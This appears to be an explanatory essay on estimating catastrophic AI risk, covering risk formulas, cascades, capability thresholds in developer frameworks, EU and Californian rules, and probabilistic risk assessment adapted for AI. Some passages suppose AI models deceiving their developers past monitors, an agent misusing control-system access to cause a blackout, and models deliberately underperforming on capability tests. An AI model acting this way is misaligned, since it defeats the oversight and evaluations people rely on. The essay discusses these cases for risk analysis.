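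It is harder to say what should replace the formula for large problems. The National Research Council recommended trying models based on game theory, in which attackers respond to defences, but said they were not yet ready for problems of realistic complexity. It also reported that some experts still accepted ordinary probabilities for narrow scenarios. AI developers face a similar difficulty with misuse, because a user who is refused help with one kind of attack can ask about another.

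### Cascades

The catastrophe model also needs an estimate of how many people the event can reach, which is difficult to make when one failure causes others. The National Research Council gives the example of a river delta in California, where fragile levees protect farmland that lies below sea level. A strong earthquake could break many of them and draw salt water into the delta, which supplies 60 per cent of the fresh water for the Los Angeles region. Los Angeles might then go without that water for nine months, although a map of the shaking would show its residents as safe. No historical record exists from which to estimate the damage, and small changes in the assumptions can change some estimates of this kind by orders of magnitude.

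*Resilience* (2026) distinguishes shocks that come from outside a system from failures that spread within it. For an outside shock such as an earthquake, an analyst can estimate how often one of a given size occurs and what share of a town it would destroy. For a failure that spreads, the analyst needs a model of how the parts affect each other. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes two ways AI could cause such failures. Other systems may build on one AI model's mistake and amplify it, or a disturbance may travel round a loop and grow with each pass.

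A simple model shows why cascades are so hard to estimate. Suppose each service that fails brings down r others on average, and each of those does the same. The total number of failures for each initial one is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

One failure becomes two if r is 0.5, five if r is 0.8, and ten if r is 0.9. An analyst who estimates 0.8 when the true value is 0.9 will therefore predict only half the damage. When r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a large cascade may stop only when no services are left to fail.

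### Averages that hide rare disasters

The dam and a city's road accidents could both average 300 deaths a year. The accidents kill about 300 people every year, while the dam kills nobody in a typical year and 30,000 in the year it fails. The city can build enough hospital beds for the road accidents, but no hospital could treat all the dam's victims in a single day.

An analyst can show the difference between the dam and the roads by reporting the probability that deaths will exceed various levels. This is similar to keeping the whole table of scenarios, as Kaplan and Garrick wanted. The analyst can also report conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases. Over the worst 1 per cent of years, it is about 30,000 deaths for the dam and slightly more than 300 for the roads.

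The average is still useful to a national agency that looks after hundreds of unrelated dams, because the dams will fail in different years and money saved on one can pay for another. It is much less useful for a catastrophe that would happen everywhere at once.

### Whether a permanent catastrophe makes risk infinite

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that people might have no ability to cope if they lost control of a powerful AI system. They add that existential catastrophes are permanent by definition, and conclude from their formula that the risk is "limitlessly great". They reach infinity by dividing by an ability to cope of zero, which is odd because the signs in their equation mean only that the parts interact.

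In the catastrophe model, if the response is useless, the share of the harm it fails to prevent is 1. The loss then equals all the harm the event would do without a response, which is finite because it can't exceed what is exposed. For example, if an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8 million deaths a year.

A formula can also divide without producing an infinity. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose one for AI agents that divides by the effectiveness of the controls, K:

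K = chance of catastrophe without the controls / chance of catastrophe with them

Controls that do nothing give a K of 1 and leave the risk unchanged. In a simulation of a warehouse robot with a corrupted sensor, K was about 1.5, so the controls cut the chance of a catastrophe by about a third. Two controls that each halve the chance give a K of 4 only if they work independently, and Karim and colleagues warn that analysts should model overlapping controls together to avoid counting the same benefit twice. The robot's final risk score was over 2.5 million, but the formula's scores are not in units of money or damage and are useful only for comparisons.

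The loss could still be unlimited if it includes everyone who would otherwise have lived in the future and their number has no limit. But that depends on how long humanity would survive and whose lives count, not on the ability to cope. Even if all future people count, their number may be finite. If 10 billion people would live in each century, and each century had a 1 per cent chance of ending in extinction from some other cause, humanity could expect about 100 more centuries and a trillion more people.

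An infinite risk would also make it impossible to compare safety measures. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend increasing a system's "nines of reliability", where a 99 per cent chance of success counts as two nines and 99.9 per cent as three. In a simple model with a constant rate of catastrophe, each extra nine makes catastrophe ten times less likely and civilisation last ten times longer on average. But a tenth of an infinite risk is still infinite, so their advice depends on treating the risk as finite.

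A permanent loss differs from one that people can recover from. This is a reason to demand a much lower probability of permanent loss, which a finite estimate can express.

### Which part each kind of AI safety work reduces

The notional formula is more useful for sorting research. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide AI safety into four areas and match each to the parts it reduces:

| Area of research | What it aims to do | Part it reduces |
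|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Make models less inclined to deceive people or seek power | Hazard |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse, hidden functions and unexpected goals | Exposure |
| Robustness | Help systems withstand attacks and unusual situations | Vulnerability |
| Systemic safety | Reduce dangers from the organisations and society around a model | All three |

The longer version of the formula includes the ability to cope, but none of the four areas is matched to it. Plans for shutting down a rogue system would belong under that term, as would the emergency services and medical stocks that Gandhi and colleagues included in their framework.

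Some of the matches depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. For example, a more robust model is also a smaller hazard to the hospital that uses it. Monitoring reduces exposure only if someone acts on the warning, such as by disconnecting an agent before it reaches more machines.

The areas also depend on each other, so a developer can't simply multiply their success rates. Suppose a model takes 100 harmful actions, of which 90 are honest mistakes and 10 are attempts to deceive its developer. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the mistakes but only 45 per cent of the deceptions. Its overall catch rate is 90 per cent, twice its rate for deceptions. If alignment work fails, the monitor is therefore likely to catch less than 90 per cent of harmful actions.

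### Whether "AI" can be the hazard

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability to criticise warnings about AI. The exposure is clear, since it is everyone's life, but Benthall objects that "AI" is too vague to be the hazard. A narrower phrase, such as agents that work for long periods with dangerous tools and no supervision, still does not specify how long the periods are or how dangerous the tools are. If AI helps someone design a virus that kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus, and if an AI system launches nuclear weapons, the direct hazard is the weapons. Benthall therefore finds it strange that people worry about AI more than about epidemiology or disarmament.

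Benthall is right that "AI" is too vague for a risk estimate, but an analyst can fix this by describing particular scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does so by mapping the steps from a cause to a harm. It also distinguishes a hazard from a "risk source", which is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or combined with something else. In the virus scenario, the virus is the hazard and the AI model is a risk source that makes its release more likely. Similarly, engineers at a chemical plant would replace a worn hose because it makes a leak of toxic chemicals more likely.

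The catastrophe model can include both AI's effect on the chance that someone releases a virus and society's capacity to limit the deaths. Suppose the virus would kill 100 million people, and AI raises the chance of its release from 1 in 1,000 per year to 1 in 200. The expected loss rises from 100,000 deaths a year to 500,000. Preventing the misuse of AI could avoid up to 400,000 of those deaths, and a vaccine programme that halved the death toll would avoid 250,000. With these invented figures, both are worth paying for. The real figures would have to come largely from biologists, as Benthall says.

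Benthall also argues that if such a virus is possible, someone would eventually make it without AI. That may be true, but a ten-year delay would be valuable if countries used it to build vaccine factories and monitor new diseases better.

The objection is weaker when the AI system itself chooses how to do harm. An analyst who named nuclear weapons as the hazard would then miss that the system, like Brown and Cox's attacker, could look for another method if people secured the weapons. Benthall accepts such agents as the hazard, but asks what makes humanity vulnerable to them and suggests studying whether people could cut off their energy and components. An analyst could start from an entry such as "an agent that can work unsupervised for a week and has the passwords to a power company's control system", which is specific enough for an engineer to estimate what the agent could reach and how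 quickly someone could stop it.

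## When a hazard alone is taken as reason to act

Regulators and companies sometimes act on a hazard without waiting for an estimate of the risk. A food regulator may ban a dye that causes cancer in rats before anyone has worked out how much of it people eat. European pesticide law works partly this way, and so do the rules AI developers have written for themselves, although the developers have begun to consider more than the hazard.

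### Processed meat and tobacco

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), sorts chemicals, foods and habits into four groups. Those in Group 1 cause cancer in humans, those in 2A probably do, and those in 2B possibly do. Group 3 contains those for which the evidence is too poor to tell. In 2015 IARC put red meat in Group 2A and processed meat, such as ham and hot dogs, in Group 1, which already contained tobacco.

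WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* explains that the groups reflect the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how likely cancer is at a given exposure. An agent in Group 1 is not necessarily more potent than one in Group 2B, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO*.

Tobacco poses a much larger cancer risk than processed meat. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic* reports that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 20, while each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18 per cent. If 10 in 1,000 non-smokers got lung cancer and 40 in 1,000 people who ate no processed meat got colorectal cancer, smoking would add 190 cases per 1,000 people, and eating 50 grams of processed meat a day would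 add about seven.

Even a small effect matters if enough people are exposed. The same page attributes over 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to eating a lot of processed meat, compared with 1 million to tobacco smoke. In a statement carried by UICC, an international union of cancer organisations, the head of IARC's classification programme said the effect of processed meat is important for public health because so many people eat it. This is a judgement about risk, which can't be made from the classification alone.

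### Two verdicts on glyphosate

In March 2015 IARC put the weedkiller glyphosate in Group 2A. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

IARC and EFSA both drew conclusions about the hazard, so the common explanation that IARC assesses hazards and regulators assess risks doesn't fit their disagreement well. It better fits the difference between IARC's finding and that of a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency, which found in 2016 that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to people through their diet. Those two findings are compatible, because a substance that can cause cancer may still be harmless in the amounts left on bread.

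IARC and EFSA could still both have been right, because a product containing glyphosate might damage DNA even if pure glyphosate does not. IARC considered both glyphosate and the products sold to farmers, which contain other chemicals that help it stick to leaves and enter them. EFSA assessed glyphosate itself, since national governments authorise the products.

IARC and EFSA also disagreed about the evidence. IARC found limited evidence that non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer, was more common among people who worked with glyphosate, while EFSA considered that evidence too weak to show a link. EFSA also used unpublished company studies, which IARC's rules exclude.

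The sharpest disagreement was over the animal studies. In one experiment with four groups of about 50 male mice, the numbers with kidney tumours were 1, 0, 1 and 3 as the dose rose from zero to the highest level. A statistical test for a trend across all four groups suggests that this pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the highest dose and no dose, three mice with tumours against one, is not statistically significant. IARC gave weight to the trend, while EFSA relied more on the direct comparisons and on the tumour rates of untreated mice in earlier experiments. Better data on how much glyphosate people eat would not settle this dispute, because it is about how to interpret the tumour counts.

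### Pesticides that the EU excludes

The dispute mattered commercially because of the EU's 2009 pesticide regulation. Under it, the EU does not approve active substances that it classes as known or presumed to cause heritable mutations. It also excludes known or presumed carcinogens, substances that harm reproduction and substances that disrupt hormones, unless people's exposure is negligible, for example because farmers use them only in closed systems. The EU can also temporarily approve some of these substances when nothing else can control a serious danger to crops.

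If the EU had classed glyphosate as a presumed human carcinogen, the law would have excluded it from ordinary farming, however small the dose in food. The EU makes its own classifications, so IARC's does not have this effect. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency concluded that the evidence did not justify classing glyphosate as a carcinogen, and the EU has since renewed its approval until 2033.

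Under the law, regulators do not have to predict how carefully millions of farmers will spray. But it can exclude a substance that farmers could use safely with gloves and a mask, and they may replace it with one that scientists have studied less. The exception for negligible exposure makes the rule less strict. In effect, once a substance is identified as hazardous, the burden of proof shifts to the company that wants to sell it, which has to show that almost nobody will come into contact with it.

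### Capability thresholds in the developers' frameworks

Most large AI developers use a similar rule, the capability threshold. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and usually run these tests on versions that do not refuse harmful requests. A developer whose model reaches a threshold must add the promised safeguards before releasing it, and in some cases before training it further.

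Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy specified which safeguards would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped that promise in February 2026, partly because it saw little point in pausing alone while competitors continued.

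The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July lists four "capability or usage" thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns the automation of research. The fourth covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they also have some capacity for independent action and deception. Because this threshold depends partly on exposure, a model could cross it without becoming more capable if the company gave it more access.

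The policy also partly covers response. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early. None of the four thresholds depends on how vulnerable a society is, but the company must also publish a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that any catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A capability test alone could not support these claims about likelihood and response.

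OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability that reaches the "High" threshold requires safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" requires them during development as well. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the company can measure it and it could plausibly cause severe harm that would not have been possible without advanced AI. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy, so coping capacity affects which hazards the company tracks.

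Exposure matters in other parts of OpenAI's framework. The company may have to reassess a model before publishing its weights, even if the model has not changed, and limiting access to trusted users counts as a safeguard. Societal vulnerability gets only a brief mention, in a warning that society has few defences against a new, highly dangerous pathogen. The tests measure what the model can do, and a group of senior staff then judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards is low enough.

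The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels". A model that reaches one needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release. Google may also alert governments if a model poses a serious danger to the public. Several of the levels' definitions refer to the additional expected harm a model would cause, which depends on who would misuse it and what they could reach. But the framework has no separate measure of how well a country could withstand an attack. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework was designed to provide one.

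### A threshold in use

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

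OpenAI did this without first estimating how many attackers would use Astra or how much damage they would do. The precautions were expensive. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company paused deployment training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs.

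On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. The hazard turned out to be as bad as feared, but OpenAI treated it as a reason to hold the model back only until the company thought the safeguards were good enough.

In November, Anthropic acted on a hazard that it expected but had not yet observed. Its threshold for automated research is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November stating that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

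### European and Californian rules

Governments have built on these frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been binding since January 2026.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Large-scale effects on the European market or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
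| Thresholds | The company sets risk tiers based on capabilities, and may add estimates of risk | The company sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| Analysis | The company models scenarios and estimates likelihood and severity | The company publishes its own method and follows it |
| Response | The company reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The company reports critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

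The Code comes much closer to requiring a full risk analysis. Touzet and colleagues note that it explicitly calls for risk modelling. It also lists factors for companies to consider, including the number of users, how the company releases the model, the balance between attackers and defenders, and the vulnerability of particular groups. The Californian law mostly requires large developers to be open about the method they choose. A company that considered only capabilities could probably comply with that law but would struggle to satisfy the Code.

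Legal definitions of catastrophe are broader than those of some companies. Stephen Casper and colleagues used the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion from such laws to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, Harvard Gazette reports. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe in California but fall far short of OpenAI's definition. Anthropic gives no figure and uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence.

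### The case for acting on the hazard

A developer can test a model's abilities before release, when there is no record of harm from its use. Exposure is much harder to foresee, because the developer doesn't know which hospitals will build on the model or which criminals will get around its safeguards.

Waiting for a full estimate can also cost more than a precaution. Suppose a two-month pause costs a developer $1 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of preventing an attack that would do $500 billion of damage. The pause is worth $5 billion on average, and it would break even if the chance were only 0.2 per cent. The developer therefore needs no precise figure, only some reason to think the chance is not one in a million. Acting "on hazard alone" thus usually involves a rough judgement of likelihood, and it is better to write that judgement down.

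The claim that abilities can be measured has weakened as models have improved. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company wanted. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. Even so, testing whether a model can find a software flaw is easier than predicting how many people will use that ability to rob a bank.

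### The case against

A hazard-based rule can restrict things that are safe where they are used. A model that can design toxins is dangerous on a public website but much less so when a dozen vetted scientists use it on an offline computer in a vaccine laboratory. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that harm was. They warned that this could make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

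The opposite mistake, dismissing a small hazard that reaches many people, may be more serious. A weak model that everyone uses can do more harm than a strong one that few people can reach, just as processed meat causes many deaths although its effect on each person is small. If a chatbot with a billion users gives seriously harmful medical advice to one in 100,000 of them each year, it harms 10,000 people, though no single conversation would come near a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework excludes persuasion partly for this kind of reason. The company believes that many of the dangers of persuasion need solutions at the level of society, and it handles them through other policies.

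Capability thresholds can miss attacks as well as everyday harm. According to the Harvard Gazette, Casper expects a major AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The most capable model may be neither. A company that guards its best model well can still leave the public exposed to a slightly older one that anyone can download.

These objections are stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary pause. A developer that delays a release for a month over an unfounded fear loses only that month, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous model's weights. A hazard alone is therefore a good reason to stop and demand evidence, particularly before an irreversible step, but a poor basis for deciding how a model may be used for the next ten years. Considering only the hazard also doesn't help with widespread minor harms,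 which developers can find only by looking at how people use their products.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues proposed combining the two approaches. A risk threshold sets a limit on acceptable risk in terms of likelihood and severity. Other industries have them. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

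Under this proposal, a company or regulator would first set a limit on risk from AI. Analysts would then model the steps from a capability to the harm and set the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Developers would mainly use capability tests to make day-to-day decisions.

A simple invented example shows how this would work. Suppose the limit is that a model may cause, on average, no more than one extra biological attack in 1,000 years, and that 20 groups a year would try to use it for one:

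extra attacks per year = groups × share that safeguards fail to stop × extra chance of success

A model without safeguards may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000. If safeguards stop 95 per cent of the groups, only one gets through each year, and the model may raise that group's chance by up to 1 in 1,000. The acceptable increase is 20 times larger with safeguards than for the same model with open weights, because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A fixed capability threshold would treat both releases alike. If the limit were on deaths rather than attacks, better hospitals and vaccines would also make a larger increase acceptable.

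The example also shows the method's weaknesses. Nobody knows how many groups would try, and a test score does not translate directly into a chance of success. Koessler and colleagues thought the main argument against relying on risk thresholds was that risk is hard to estimate. They also warned that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates, and suggested having different assessors estimate each step of an attack so that none could easily steer the total. They therefore wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve.

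Agreeing on the limit would be hard too. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. They argue that regulators have the most legitimate claim to set it, though companies could start experimenting straight away. An explicit limit would make it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that the risk had been acceptable all along.

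Developers and regulators have since taken up parts of this idea. Google's definitions refer to expected harm, Anthropic reports on remaining risk, and the EU's Code lets companies use risk estimates in their tiers. Touzet and colleagues go further and propose that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has put a maximum probability of catastrophe in its framework, so outsiders cannot check whether their capability thresholds are at the right level.

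Both companies also allow for what their competitors do. If another developer releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and its safeguards stay stricter than the competitor's. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its oversight trust when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a comparison with competitors. Koessler and colleagues had warned that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. If ten companies each added a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, each could truthfully call its own share small, but the public would face a total of about 1 in 100. A regulator would have to set any limit on that total, because no company controls the other nine.

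## How the full risk of advanced AI is estimated

A regulator that set a limit on the total risk from AI would need an estimate of that risk to compare with the limit. Nuclear regulators have had such estimates for their industry since the 1970s. Researchers have recently tried to produce them for AI by adapting the nuclear method, modelling particular kinds of attack and asking large panels of experts. For a catastrophe by 2030, the estimates range from well under 1 per cent to over 20 per cent, though the people who gave them were mostly estimating different things.

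### Probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power

In a probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant, analysts start with an event that disrupts normal operation, such as the loss of outside power. They then trace what happens if each safety system works or fails, looking for sequences that damage the reactor's core.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses its outside supply once in 20 years. Both backup generators fail to start on 1 in 1,000 of those occasions, and the crew then fails to restore power in time on 1 in 10:

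0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 per year

This sequence would damage the core about once in 200,000 years. The analysts repeat the calculation for burst pipes, fires and other starting events, then add up the results. The total matters to a regulator, but the separate sequences are often more useful to engineers because they show which pump or generator contributes most to it.

Core damage doesn't necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant. To estimate the risk to the public, analysts also account for the chance that the containment building leaks, the wind direction, how many people live downwind and how long they need to leave. A full nuclear assessment therefore covers exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity as well as the hazard.

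### The version for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI. Assessors begin with a list of the system's "aspects", which include what it can do, what it knows about dangerous subjects and what its surroundings allow it to do, such as use the internet. For each aspect, they sample hazards it could create. They then trace causal pathways between the aspect and harm to society, working in both directions, and put the likelihood and severity of each harm into broad bands. They record the evidence, assumptions and estimates in a workbook, which combines the estimates into a report card.

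The nuclear method needed changing because a neural network does not divide into parts as a power plant does. An engineer can draw a power grid as generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. Nobody can yet do this for a large neural network, though researchers are studying how such networks work internally. Its developers did not design its decision rules, which change with retraining and new versions. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may find new ways to fail, for instance by meeting its objective in a way its designers did not expect. They compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

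An assessor can avoid some of this difficulty by starting from what the system does. Wisakanto and colleagues consider the start and end of a pathway the hardest to analyse, because the start lies inside the model and the end involves harm spreading through society. The middle, where the system acts on its immediate surroundings, is usually easier to follow. For example, an assessor can find out which machines a password gives access to without knowing why an agent would misuse it.

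Sampling hazards from a list is more systematic than testing only the dangers that happen to be in the news. But sampling can't show that the list is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" accidents is still needed.

### How doubt multiplies along a pathway

Generators have long test records, but there is no comparable record for most of the steps in an AI catastrophe. This is why Wisakanto and colleagues use bands, often a factor of ten wide, rather than exact probabilities. Here is an invented pathway for an AI agent that works at an electricity company:

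| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| The agent obtains access to the control system within a year | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| It sends a harmful command that nobody stops in time | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| The blackout lasts long enough to kill people | 0.1 to 1 |

Multiplying the low ends gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 100. The assessor was unsure of each step by only a factor of ten, but the result is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. If a regulator's limit were 1 in 10,000 per year, this estimate could not show whether the company had met it.

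The extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because the assessor would have to be wrong in the same direction three times. If each true value is equally likely to lie anywhere within its band on a logarithmic scale, the product falls between about 0.00005 and 0.002 nine times in ten. That is a 46-fold range rather than a thousandfold one, and the average is about 0.0006. But errors are often not independent. An assessor who underestimates the agent's capabilities will probably set all three probabilities too low.

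Better evidence about a single step also narrows the full range. If tests narrowed the first band to 0.02 to 0.04, the full range would shrink from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 200. The last step depends on hospitals' backup power and how fast engineers can restore the grid, so the company would learn little about it from more tests of the model.

Touzet and colleagues compared five mature industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) and found that all of them combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. A nuclear regulator may require a reactor to survive a particular pipe break even with one safety system out of action, however unlikely the break is. AI developers can offer few guarantees of this kind because they can't inspect a model's logic as an engineer inspects a cooling circuit. Touzet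 and colleagues therefore want more research on AI systems whose behaviour engineers can prove.

They also argue that scenarios and estimates should be used together, because estimates tend to cover whatever is easy to measure when there are no scenarios to guide them, and scenarios alone don't help anyone choose between precautions. They found that published attempts to quantify AI risk often overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on each other, which is also the problem with the three bands above.

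### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

The most detailed numerical models so far deal with cyberattacks, where there are at least records of past crimes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine, ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to state agencies that steal secrets. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. An invented example shows how AI could affect the result:

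| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $72 million |

No single factor rises by more than 60 per cent, but expected damage is 3.6 times as high. Similarly, Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed to the increases and none was the main cause across the nine models.

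They estimated an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The attacker has to succeed at every step, such as getting into a network and then stealing passwords. Their estimates for a world without AI drew on police reports, case studies and figures from security companies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely.

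They then had to convert a model's test scores into estimates of how well criminals using it would succeed. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, with 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of real software flaws. Experts considered what an attacker could do with a model able to solve a task of a given difficulty. The underlying method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), requires a best guess and a confidence interval for each factor at about five levels of ability. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values from those intervals to produce a range for the total damage.

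Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one of the nine models in a Delphi exercise, in which people give estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise. Murray and colleagues also had language models stand in for experts, because using people for every factor in all nine models would have been slow and expensive. The language models roughly matched the experts on probabilities. On quantities such as the number of attackers, they often predicted smaller increases, and they were more confident, particularly about very capable AI. Their greater confidence is worrying in an estimate of rare disasters, because too narrow a range leaves out the worst cases.

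In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 raised the expected damage. It was significantly higher still for an AI system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. The second result is probably more relevant now, since Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact figures for decisions. The estimates are more useful for comparing factors and for letting critics identify the particular number they think is wrong.

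### Which models go beyond the hazard

The cyber models represent exposure by the kind and size of the target, and vulnerability by the attack's chance of success. Two pairs of models compare small and large targets to see whether AI lets criminals attack organisations that were previously too well defended. The models have no separate factor for response, so if a company restored its files from backups in a day, its quick recovery would show up only as a lower figure for damage.

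In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) describe their model for monitoring an AI system after release. They define risk as expected harm and account for how many people and systems an outcome could affect. The basic version divides the risk among the system's data, hardware and model, but leaves out where people use the system and who oversees it. They call this a first approximation and allow for more components. Without these, no component would specifically cover a change in use, such as from playing chess to prescribing drugs.

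*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models only the hazard. In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among more capable AI, safety research and paying customers during an 18-month period of rapid progress. In the main scenario, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI is 75 per cent. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts it to 51 per cent. If the chance is instead 25 per cent, the same policy cuts it to 14 per cent.

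These are not forecasts. Gan took the starting figures from other people's judgements and calls the results a conditional scenario. What the model contributes is easier to see from the cumulative hazard H, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

The policy roughly halves H in both cases. H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 as the chance drops from 75 to 51 per cent, and from 0.29 to 0.15 as it drops from 25 to 14 per cent. The 51 per cent figure is therefore mostly a result of the assumed starting chance of 75 per cent, rather than a finding.

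| Model | Exposure | Vulnerability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Can be a step in a pathway | Can be a step in a pathway | Can be a step in a pathway |
| Murray and colleagues | Kind and size of target | Chance that an attack succeeds | Only within damage |
| Banerjee and Raju | In the definition of harm, not among the three components | In the definition of harm, not among the three components | Not separate |
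| Gan | No | No | No |

Forecasts can also separate the hazard from the defences against it. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports estimates by 46 specialists and 22 leading general forecasters of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They gave separate estimates for different levels of AI ability and for different safeguards. The specialists expected the risk to rise substantially if language models passed certain tests. A government can use these separate estimates to compare safeguards, which a single overall probability wouldn't allow.

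### What 272 experts expected

Most AI risks have no numerical model, so researchers ask experts to estimate them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Delphi survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Participants estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers.

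For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the following five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, over a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once for business as usual and once for a world that makes "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Here are the average chances of catastrophe for some of them:

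| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation |
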